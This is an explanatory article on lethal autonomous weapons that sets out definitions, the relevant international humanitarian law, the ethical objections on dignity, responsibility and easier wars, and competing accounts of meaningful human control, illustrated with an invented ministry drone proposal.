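# Meaningful human control of lethal autonomous weapons and the use of value sensitive design

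## What autonomous weapons, human control and value sensitive design are

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some, like the mine, are old and simple. Others combine an aircraft, cameras and software, and can search a wide area for targets. They are usually called "lethal" autonomous weapons, although a weapon that destroys an empty radar station on its own also meets the definition. For more than a decade, diplomats, lawyers, soldiers and engineers have argued over whether such weapons are acceptable and on what conditions. Much of the argument is about meaningful human control, which means control over the use of force that goes beyond a person's nominal approval, but people disagree about what it requires. Value sensitive design is a method, originally from computing, for building moral values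 into a technology from the start. Some researchers propose using it to turn the demand for control into features of a weapon.

### A definition by function

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, gives one of the more detailed definitions in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Under this definition, a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure heat, movement, shape, speed, a radar signal or the like. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, a general description of a kind of target in terms that sensors can detect. A profile can contain the infrared signature of one type of tank, but it cannot specify the tank that shelled a village that morning. The user therefore picks a category of target, an area and a period, and usually does not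 know which object will set off a strike, or exactly when and where.

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence under this definition. Even a crude fuse can meet it, though a very advanced aircraft may not. Software that steers a missile or keeps it locked on a target does not make the missile an autonomous weapon if a person has already selected that target. The ICRC also rejects the common description of a weapon "deciding" to attack, because a person always decides to launch it.

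The US Department of Defense defines the term in much the same way. Its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, also counts weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definitions differ on borderline cases. The directive's first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), did not apply to mines, which the ICRC includes. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the term still has no settled meaning and people routinely confuse its sub-types. Government experts did, however, agree that year on a characterisation close to the ICRC's. The differences matter most to anyone who wants to count such weapons or know which ones a treaty would cover.

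### From the mine to the drone that recognises vehicles

Weapons that fit the functional definition range from very simple sensing to very complex. A mine, which the ICRC calls a rudimentary autonomous weapon, is at the simple end. It stays in one place and explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes near. A close-in defence gun on a warship, such as the American Phalanx, is more complex. It tracks incoming missiles and fires at them faster than a crew could approve each shot. A loitering munition circles over an area until something matching its target profile appears. Many loitering munitions need a human to approve the specific target, but *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), names the Harpy as one that does not and that militaries had already deployed. A drone whose software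 compares camera images with a profile of, say, an armoured vehicle is at the complex end, because it must pick out the target among many objects that look a little like it.

Human control does not shrink steadily along this scale. The mine is the crudest of these weapons and has a terrible record with civilians. Its use was restricted in 1980 and 1996, and in 1997 most states banned mines that a person sets off. The ship's gun is far more sophisticated, yet UNIDIR asked why systems like it had raised so little concern. The ICRC's description of current practice suggests an answer. Militaries typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a person watching who can intervene. The ICRC also sees these practices loosening as militaries invest in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and a wider range of targets.

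In an invented example from the complex end of the scale, a defence ministry is considering a drone that would fly to an area marked on a map, search it for armoured vehicles and attack the ones it finds. Enemy armour moves through the area, which is near a road that civilians also use, with buses, lorries and tractors pulling trailers. The ministry has not built or bought anything yet. Its staff have a short proposal, and they doubt whether people could keep such a weapon under control.

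The ministry could use much of the same hardware without having an autonomous weapon. In a remotely piloted drone, a distant crew picks the target and releases the weapon. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British weapons-policy organisation Article 36, reproduces a statement in which the British government described its Reaper drones this way. In a decision-support system, software proposes targets or attacks and a person decides. If the drone only sent what it found to a screen, and an officer decided on each attack, the recognition software would be decision support.

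In engineering terms, little separates an autonomous weapon from a drone that only reports targets. The Article 36 paper quotes a 2011 British doctrine note describing an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. A software setting could thus change the aircraft's category while its airframe, camera and target profile stayed the same.

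### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sets out a popular set of labels for robotic weapons, based on the human's role. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can do both while an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop does both without any human input or interaction. With the ministry's drone, an officer could confirm every vehicle, the drone could attack unless an officer stops it, or it could attack with nobody watching.

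The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's position but leave out much else that matters, such as how long the person has to react, what the screen shows, and whether a refusal would surprise anyone. Human Rights Watch allowed for part of this problem from the start by counting a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. A human in the loop can also lack real control. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for treaty delegates by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, takes it as a premise that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without clarity or awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense. This risk is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation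 without enough scrutiny.

The labels can also mislead by suggesting that a person in the loop has more control than a person outside it. Suppose one officer approves strikes on forty vehicles an hour from grainy images, with a few seconds for each. A second officer sees none of the strikes, but has sent an autonomous drone for ten minutes over a stretch of desert that a patrol has just found empty of civilians. The first officer is in the loop and the second is out of it, but it would be hard to argue that the first has more control over who dies. UNIDIR reports a similar view, that people can exercise enough control through a system's design and its reliable, predictable operation, without a human in the loop for each attack. Whether that is enough is one of the main disagreements between accounts of control.

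Official policy depends less on the labels than public debate does. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the labels to the American terms and found that the directive's "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons with a human on the loop as well as those without one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. Two years after the revision, Michael Horowitz, who had been the Pentagon official responsible for the policy at the time, was still correcting officials and commentators who said it required a human in the loop (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz 2025). The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves open how much judgement is appropriate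 and when.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Legal duties help clarify the purpose of human control. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks.

Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. A commander may attack a tank but not a bus. But a civilian lorry that the enemy has requisitioned becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, and loses that status when that use ends. A target profile can register the lorry's shape, but not this change in status. The ICRC therefore considers tanks and warships, which are military by nature, a much safer category than converted trucks, since fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. On this point, the ministry's choice of armoured vehicles is one of the easier cases.

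Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a broken-down tank stands next to a queue of cars at a crossing. It remains a lawful target, but destroying it would gain little and would probably kill many of the people waiting, so the commander must hold fire. If the same tank were leading an assault, the advantage would be greater and the judgement harder. The law provides no formula for this judgement, and Article 36 argues that none could exist, because the rule requires a moral judgement by someone who could have chosen otherwise.

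Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. For example, a commander targeting a tank can wait for a bus coming up behind it to pass. The duty also covers checking the target, choosing the weapon and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. According to the ICRC, a commander may be obliged not to use an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike.

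A commander using an ordinary weapon can apply all three duties to a particular target at a particular time, but the user of an autonomous weapon has no particular target when switching it on. On the ICRC's reading, the user must therefore judge beforehand every strike the weapon might carry out over the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Opinions differ on an underlying question, whether an attack begins at activation or only when the weapon finds something to strike. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It regards activating the weapon there as an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids. The road near the search area raises the same problem, so the practical consequences for the ministry are still severe despite the disagreement about when an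 attack begins.

The ICRC campaigns for a new treaty, while some governments read existing law more permissively than it does. The British note of 2011 accepted that an aircraft firing on its own sensors would be "entirely legal", provided its controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly. The note predicted that this would be very hard in practice. The ICRC objects that people have a legal duty to make this assessment themselves and cannot hand it to a machine, however well the machine performs.

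### Where the two terms come from

The phrase "human control" was common before "meaningful" was added to it. A group of experts meeting in Berlin warned of the loss of human control in 2010, and in March 2013 a British minister promised in Parliament that weapon systems would always operate under it. A month later the organisation Article 36, named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, found that promise hard to reconcile with the doctrine note. It pointed out that somebody always sets the parameters of a weapon's mission, even for a fully autonomous one, so a promise of human control alone would not rule out any weapon. Article 36 asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", requiring at least adequate information for the people responsible, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for its outcome.

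UNIDIR credits the organisation with coining the phrase, and noticed in 2014 that people were dropping the last three words. Some speakers then meant control over the weapon, others over its selection and attack functions, and others over each attack. For Roff, "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept needs further collective definition. This vagueness helped governments with very different aims to discuss the idea at all, but it is much less useful to an engineer who has to build something. UNIDIR observes that the law already works with undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

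Value sensitive design is a method for engineers that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, at first for computer systems. They start from the claim that technology is not neutral, since a design makes some values easier to honour and others harder. For example, a separate safety lever on a rifle protects the soldier and bystanders from an accidental shot but delays a deliberate one. A safety catch built into the trigger also guards against accidents and removes the delay. This may suit the soldier but harm the person in the line of fire, because the soldier has less time to reconsider. A value here means whatever a person or group considers important in life, so the designer has to ask whose values count as well as which.

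The work consists of three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify which values are at stake, who holds them and how to handle conflicts between them. They consider both direct stakeholders, who use the technology, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. For the ministry's drone, the direct stakeholders include operators and commanders, and the indirect ones include people who drive along the road. In the empirical investigation, designers study these people through interviews, observation and measurement, for instance to learn how operators behave when a screen fills up with alerts. In the technical investigation, they examine how particular features support or obstruct the values. If the camera cannot tell a tractor from an armoured car at dusk, farmers' safety is at stake, and the designers may have to return to the conceptual questions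 and consult different people. Roff noted early on that, for weapons, national security and commercial confidentiality can curtail the public dialogue the method would draw on.

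## Deciding whether such a weapon may be built at all

Value sensitive design helps engineers who are building something, but someone has to decide beforehand whether to build it. The ministry considering the armoured-vehicle drone can still easily refuse. Critics of autonomous weapons give four main reasons for refusing: that machines cannot make the judgements the law requires, that killing by machine violates human dignity, that nobody could fairly be blamed for the wrongful harm the weapon causes, and that cheap autonomous weapons make wars easier to start and will spread to armed groups.

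An engineer can do more about some of these objections than about others. Contingent objections depend on facts that could change, such as the quality of a camera or the number of civilians nearby, while principled objections would stand however well the weapon worked and wherever people used it. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, makes much the same distinction by asking "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" He thinks the second question is still open even once a machine picks targets as well as a soldier does, though for some people the inquiry ends there. Campaigners tend to raise both kinds of objection together. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement issued with two other organisations, cites indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias along with the threat to human dignity.

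### The judgements that the law demands

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues that two principles of the law of armed conflict, distinction and proportionality, require a person to make a considered judgement about the particular situation. In his view, an automated process cannot make such a judgement, so a state that leaves the decision to one fails in its legal duty, even though no existing rule mentions machines. Asaro finds the requirement for human judgement implicit in current law and wants a treaty to make it explicit.

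The premise about what machines cannot do has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is that today's sensors and software are not good enough, which could change. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) defends the ambitious version. He argues that moral properties such as innocence do not reduce to physical ones, so a programmer can only give a machine physical stand-ins for them. His example is a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light-blue uniforms who are not close to other bipeds. This rule might pick out enemy soldiers quite often, and more training might improve the match. In Miller's view, though, the machine would still have no moral discernment, and the people who chose the rule would have made the moral judgement in advance for every case. He thinks Israeli targeting software in Gaza illustrates the danger, because it seems to apply a crude numerical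 version of proportionality that puts tens of civilians at extreme risk for one target.

Miller also contrasts war with chess, where the board is fixed and both players know all the rules. What counts as proportionate in a city battle depends partly on what is morally at stake in winning it, and this can change during a single war.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin answers that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers. Dakota Digital Academy's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* reports his argument that a machine feels no fear, hunger, fatigue or anger over a dead friend. It also has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire when in doubt, where a soldier might have to shoot in self-defence. Heyns opposes full autonomy but concedes much of this. He calls human compliance with the law "appallingly low" and thinks it unreasonable to expect perfection from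 a machine. He would have experts compare the results of attacks and see whether they could tell which ones a machine had targeted. If the machine consistently did as well as people or better, he would accept that it could target properly.

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) argue in *The Future of War* that if weapons could recognise targets and judge situations at least as well as people, and followed the laws of war, then only such weapons should fight. Part of their argument is that human beings seldom act on reasons they had beforehand, while software always does, so only a machine can act ethically. But if soldiers are rarely responsible because they rarely act for reasons, the same is true of programmers and commanders, and a law of war addressed to any of them would have little point. Their more modest argument, that tireless and dispassionate weapons might commit fewer atrocities,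 does not rely on this premise, but it still requires weapons that can tell combatants from civilians. Umbrello and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether anyone can build them.

The case for the more humane machine therefore rests partly on evidence and partly on prediction. Soldiers do commit atrocities out of fear and revenge, but whether a machine would do better in the same places has to be tested. Some of the benefit does not require autonomy, since a remote operator is not in danger either, and software that advises a soldier could recommend holding fire. Asaro would spend the research money on improving human decisions in this way. *Crimes of dispassion* (2023) also questions whether a lack of anger amounts to restraint. When superiors authorise killing and it becomes routine, the people who order it can lose their moral inhibitions, and autonomous weapons would strengthen the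 effects of both authorisation and routine.

Miller's objection to the machine is one of principle, but a narrower use may still avoid it, because a weapon that cannot weigh civilian deaths against military gain is less of a problem where there are no civilians.

### Dignity

Heyns would reject an autonomous weapon on grounds of dignity even if it passed his comparison and killed fewer civilians than soldiers would. He and Asaro argue, roughly, that it is wrong to take a person's life unless a human being has considered the reasons for taking it. No human being does this with a fully autonomous weapon, because whoever activates it does not decide whom it will kill. In their view, the weapon therefore violates the dignity of the people it kills, including enemy soldiers who are lawful targets. Heyns sees autonomous weapons as the second step in removing the attacker. Remotely piloted drones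 took the attacker physically away from the place of the attack, and autonomous weapons would make the attacker "psychologically" absent as well. Asaro concludes that people and states have a duty not to let an automated process initiate lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". Kahn (2022), who labels this view "Prohibitionism" and looks for an alternative to it, grants that its premises are intuitive.

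The usual reply to the dignity objection is that accepted weapons such as artillery and missiles raise the same problem. Gunners who shell a map reference also do not know whom they will kill, yet few people conclude that artillery violates human dignity. Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepts that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some specific settings, but objects that these weapons fail to show respect for the enemy. A response with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this supposed difference from accepted weapons "illusory". Sharkey (2018), who is sympathetic to the dignity objections, also finds that other weapons compromise dignity and that the concept is ambiguous. She advises opponents to use several kinds of objection rather than rely on dignity alone.

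Users of autonomous weapons set an area and a period, much as gunners choose a place and a moment, so a defender of the dignity argument cannot easily use that choice to distinguish artillery from autonomous weapons. Suppose gunners fire a shell at a grid square and kill one tank crew, and a drone searches the same square and kills another. No human being considered those particular men in either case, but a machine classified the second crew as targets. Some people find this more degrading than being killed by a shell, while others think that a weapon that checks before it strikes is at least no worse. No experiment would settle this disagreement. The dignity argument either condemns much ordinary artillery fire as well or depends on the conviction that being classified by a machine is what degrades a person.

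*Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* points out that some arguments from duty support particularly restrictive readings of meaningful human control. Asaro's phrase "each and every case", for instance, seems to exclude a drone that an officer could stop but did not have to approve. Heyns is more permissive and accepts autonomy as long as people remain the real decision-makers and someone is accountable. He also limits his concern to force against people, which leaves out an attack on an empty radar station but usually includes one on an armoured vehicle, because there is usually a crew inside.

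### The responsibility gap

Sparrow made his best-known argument nine years earlier, in a paper with the same title as the one by Article 36. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It has all the facts and has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, but it is unclear whom they should charge here. The argument runs as follows:

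1. It is ethical to use a weapon in war only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer for acts that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer cannot justly answer for targets that the machine chose for itself.
4. The machine cannot answer for anything, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

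Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He also gives a practical reason, which is that war crimes nobody can prosecute would soon become more common. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to a weapon for which this is the normal case.

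Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible. Programmers would be at fault if they were negligent. But if the makers have disclosed that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the people who send it into battle take on that risk. A machine that learns may also act on its experience more than on its program, and blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander could be held responsible instead, as officers who order artillery fire already are for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses, because the commander's orders would no longer determine what it did. The more autonomous the weapon became, the less fair it would be to blame the commander. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their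 commanders to control and too young to be blameworthy.

The machine is the only remaining candidate for punishment, but punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that mattered morally. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a person, and sending it to die would defeat the purpose of using machines to spare soldiers.

Whether the argument applies depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow's aircraft has something like beliefs and desires and forms its own ends, while the functional definition requires only sensors and a target profile. Sparrow noticed the difference. He includes the BAT, an American munition that homes in on tanks by their sound, in his list of existing weapons, and concludes that existing systems are still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The ministry's drone would closely resemble the BAT, so on Sparrow's own terms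 an officer could fairly be held responsible for it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* criticizes the argument more generally, claiming that the argument presupposes something incoherent and that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

This does not fully close the responsibility gap. Software trained to recognise vehicles may have no desires and still behave in ways its users cannot foresee, and an officer who could not have known what it would do has some excuse. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. A court could then try that person, who could hardly call it unfair after volunteering. But accepting responsibility would not give a general more control over the weapon or a better answer for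 relatives who ask why it struck. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the premise about punishing machines, but that dispute hardly matters for a drone without a mental life.

### Miller's answer from collective responsibility

Sparrow looks for one person to blame, but Miller thinks there are usually several. Miller distinguishes causal responsibility, which a volcano or a robot can have, from moral responsibility, which only human beings can have. People also have institutional responsibility, which comes with a role such as commander. People act jointly when each does their part towards a shared end, knowing that the end also depends on the others. Each is then responsible for their own part and, together with the others, for the outcome.

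In Miller's example, a soldier reports a man digging who may be planting a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, and analysts conclude that he is planting one. Their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. The soldier, analysts, commander and operator killed the man together, and all of them share moral responsibility for his death.

Miller argues that software that takes over the analyst's or the operator's task does not take over their share of the responsibility, because a machine has no intentions and cannot occupy a role with moral duties. The people around it remain responsible. They include the politicians and commanders who used the weapon although they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable, and the designers, manufacturers and operators who had this information. On this account, the weapon's unpredictability does not excuse them, because it was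 one of the risks they had to consider before deploying it.

When responsibility is shared, a court may find no one guilty of much, for example if forty people each contributed a little to a massacre. Miller therefore wants institutions to create duties in advance by defining who checks the machine's selections, who can stop it and who is liable. Commanders would generally face heavier punishment than subordinates. A whole unit could be criminally liable for a very grave and avoidable outcome, including members who only failed to prevent or report it. Tracing, a related condition of control, requires that a system's acts lead back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

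This answer is convincing for weapons like the ministry's drone. It implies that the gap is not inevitable, because whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for a harm depends largely on how a state has set up its chain of command. Nobody could foresee some of the remaining harms even with due care, but ordinary weapons cause such harms too.

Joint responsibility does not make every weapon acceptable to Miller. He would ban weapons with the human out of the loop, because only people can respond to moral reasons and they must therefore be able to intervene. Weapons with a human in the loop are acceptable in principle, and he prefers them wherever they can do the job. Where they cannot, a weapon with a human on the loop may be acceptable, depending on the situation:

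- The staff have enough time and information to judge every target and override the weapon.
- There are too many attackers to judge one by one, but someone can stop the whole process before it starts or at any point during it. Miller's example is a warship under attack from a squadron of aircraft, with no civilians present.
- There is a single attacker, and nobody has time for an informed judgement, although someone could physically press the override. Here Miller imagines a suicide pilot about to drop a massively destructive bomb on a city. Civilians near the attacker may die, but far more will die if the attack succeeds.

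Miller treats the warship and the suicide pilot as real dilemmas, and says only that using the weapon could be justified there.

Miller's ban on weapons that nobody can override is less secure than his account of responsibility. He finds it hard to see why anyone would design such a weapon, but Sparrow had already given a military reason in 2007. An enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its operator, and a weapon that needs no link has a longer range and a better chance of surviving. The ban is also in some tension with Miller's defence of weapons that learn. He tolerates their unpredictability when the warhead is small, the range is short, no civilians are near and the weapon does not learn during the mission. The same restrictions would make some unsupervised missions look tolerable too, such as ten minutes over empty desert. Miller could reply that even there a crew might climb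 out of their vehicle and surrender, and nobody could call off the strike.

### Easier wars and the duty to spare soldiers

The remaining argument for prohibition is that autonomous weapons will make war more likely. Governments hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die. Autonomous weapons keep those soldiers away from the fighting and may also be cheap, so governments that have them will go to war more readily. Asaro adds that the weapons could spread to armed groups and that automated forces could start or escalate a conflict that no leader intended. He compares this last risk to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading drove the Dow Jones share index down by about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent.

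The philosopher Bradley Strawser regards protecting soldiers as a duty. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) cites him and Arkin for the view that there may be a moral obligation to develop and use autonomous weapons. On this view, a commander needs a good reason to order soldiers into danger, and has none if a machine can do the same justified task equally well.

Protecting soldiers is not enough to justify autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone keeps them safe too. Strawser wrote about uninhabited aircraft, and he later opposed fully autonomous weapons. According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he and two co-writers argued that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. The duty to protect soldiers that he argued for favours an autonomous weapon only where a remote pilot would not do, for instance under jamming. Umbrello (2019), in *Lethal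 Autonomous Weapons*, adds that full autonomy could prevent the trauma that drone pilots suffer.

Critics who raise the threshold objection have to explain why a state should keep its own soldiers at risk to discourage its politicians from going to war. They also predict that autonomous weapons will make war more likely, while other writers predict the opposite. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, argues that the weapons could serve as an alternative to war. Umbrello and colleagues suggest that the threat of retaliation by a swarm could deter attacks and might even make nuclear arsenals irrelevant. They also report that American drone strikes became more frequent as drones proved cheap and effective. This gives the critics some support, although more strikes within existing conflicts do not necessarily mean more wars.

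The spread of these weapons raises the question of what one country's refusal to build them would achieve. Umbrello thinks a ban would only drive research to places where nobody could monitor it. But most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, even though a determined state can evade any arms treaty. Schwarz (2025) writes in *On the new demise of ethics* that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have sped up the development of military AI while ethical consideration of other people has faded. If others are building such weapons, that is as good a reason to agree on common rules as to build them too.

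### Which objections a designer could meet

*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* groups the objections into strategic, military and ethical concerns, but the ministry needs to know which of them it could do something about.

| Objection | Could better design meet it? | Could narrower use meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors mistake civilians for targets | Yes, if tests bear it out | Largely, far away from civilians |
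| No human weighs civilian harm against military gain | Not by software alone, if Miller is right | Yes, where there are no civilians to harm |
| Nobody can fairly answer for the harm | Partly, if the weapon stays predictable and people have clear duties | Partly, if the commander can foresee what the weapon will meet |
| Killing by machine violates dignity | Only by giving each decision back to a person | Only if the targets have nobody inside or nearby |
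| Wars become easier to start and the weapons spread | No, and a better weapon may make it worse | Hardly |

The objection from dignity is the only one that holds for as long as the weapon kills people without a human decision about them. The objection about war depends on how governments behave, which engineers cannot change, so it is a matter for parliaments, export controls and treaties.

A principled objection to a weapon does not settle what the law should be. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, Leveringhaus (2022) asks separately whether autonomous weapons are morally repugnant and whether international law should therefore prohibit them. A ministry that accepts the dignity argument can decline to build the weapon without waiting for a treaty, while a ministry that rejects the argument may still want a treaty because it fears the weapons will spread.

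### The ministry's answer

The ministry's proposal does not mention anyone supervising the drone. Recognition worries the staff least, because tests can show how often the camera mistakes a tractor for an armoured car. They worry more about the road, where a target profile could match the broken-down tank beside the queue of cars but would not include the reason for holding fire. Without supervision, the drone would have to stay away from the road or fly only when no civilians were nearby.

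Assigning responsibility looks manageable because the drone would use a fixed profile and would not learn in flight. The ministry could also name the people who approve the profile, choose the area and order the launch.

The staff disagree about whether the drone would respect the dignity of the crews it attacks. One adviser agrees with Asaro that a human being must consider each crew before an attack, so she would accept the drone only as decision support for an officer. Her colleagues reply that without the drone, the army would shell the same vehicles and show the men inside no more respect. More research will not end this disagreement, so the minister has to take a position.

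Miller's rules permit fewer uses of an autonomous drone than the proposal assumes. As long as the radio link works and the vehicles come a few at a time, an officer could confirm each one, and Miller would prefer that arrangement. If the link fails, nobody can stop the drone, so his ban applies. His rules would therefore permit an autonomous version mainly when more vehicles attack than an officer could judge one by one, in an area without civilians.

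The minister agrees with the colleagues on dignity but rejects the drone that flies with no one monitoring it. The staff may continue to study versions in which an officer confirms every attack or can stop it. They may not order anything until they can state what that officer would need to know and be able to do. If they cannot, the minister will refuse permission.

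## Stating what would count as meaningful control

Before the ministry can order a drone, its staff have to state what a supervising officer would need to know and be able to do. Requiring an officer to approve every attack would not ensure control, because the officer could follow that rule without controlling anything. It would, however, be the simplest rule, and it is easy to write into a contract and verify.

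### Approving a strike and setting its limits

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. A human fires every shot, but without knowing what it will hit or why.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain more generally why a person's presence does not amount to control. The person may lack information, or may have no option except to press the button. Other people may already have made the most morally important decisions, such as which objects count as targets. Even an officer with good information and a real choice may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the machine can do.

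People who act long before a strike can have more control over it than the person who releases the weapon. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) retells a 2019 example from Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting. A pilot flies through cloud and heavy rain at night to bomb a military compound. Before take-off, specialists have identified the compound, fixed its coordinates, chosen GPS-guided bombs and estimated that the risk to civilians is low. The aircraft's computer suggests the moment of release, the pilot agrees, and the bombs steer themselves. By then the planners have made most of the decisions about who will die, and the pilot cannot see the compound or check the estimate of civilian risk.

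The planners' control is also limited, because their knowledge of the compound gets older during the flight. Much of the disagreement between accounts of meaningful control is about how far good preparation can replace a person who is watching when the weapon strikes.

### Information, action and accountability

In 2013, Article 36 demanded information, action and accountability, and described the information in the most detail. As Horowitz and Scharre summarise it, the information had to cover the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. The person with the light bulb clearly lacks this information. But Article 36 did not specify how much information is adequate, and it said little about the weapon itself.

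Roff and Moyes filled some of this gap with a list of four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the process while this information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- People are accountable to a certain standard.

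Predictability depends on the place as well as the machine, so the same drone can be predictable over a desert and unpredictable beside a road. A commander is less able to foresee what the weapon will do as the area gets wider, the mission longer and the surroundings more complex. Reliability includes failing safely when something breaks. Timely intervention is a weaker condition than it sounds, since Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene instead of a person, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

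Roff and Moyes are stricter about what people must control. They argue that a human being has to apply the law to each attack at the tactical level, so a general's order for the whole campaign is not enough. An autonomous weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a new human order. Otherwise armed forces could call a whole day's operation one "attack" and approve it only once, in the morning. Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has settled how far apart two strikes can be and still belong to one attack. If the ministry's drone hit two vehicles three kilometres and twenty minutes apart, lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it needed one order or two.

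Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* raises two objections to lists like Article 36's. The first is that accountability is not part of control, because it matters only after an attack and has no effect on how the weapon behaves. This is partly right, but people who expect to answer for an outcome have a reason to prepare more carefully, and Roff and Moyes value accountability for this effect too. The second is that such lists overlook the judgement people exercise before they activate the weapon. This objection applies less to Roff and Moyes, who want human control to begin with design, purchasing and training. They doubt that designers will provide for human control unless someone outside the project insists on it.

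### Control as armed forces exercise it now

Horowitz and Scharre start from weapons already in use. They argue that states will not adopt a definition that rules out weapons they use without controversy, and that such a definition would also miss whatever is new about autonomy. In one of their examples, a fighter pilot fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, and all the information comes from sensors and computers. They count this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the readings with knowledge of the missile, the likely targets and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. Another example is a defensive gun that fires without approval for each shot, a type that at least 30 countries had in 2015. Its crew exercise control by setting its rules, deciding when to switch it on and staying ready to switch it off.

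From cases like these, Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

No single person needs to understand the whole attack. One officer may select the target and another may release the weapon, and each is responsible for their own part.

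The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on military robots, had asked for much more in 2014. It wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since planning, time to deliberate about the target, and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can stop a stone after throwing it.

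This reply works against the committee's standards if they apply to every weapon, but less well if they apply only to autonomous weapons. A person throwing a stone has chosen the target before letting go, whereas a drone that searches for vehicles selects its targets after launch. More can still go wrong after the drone is launched, so an order to stop is more useful.

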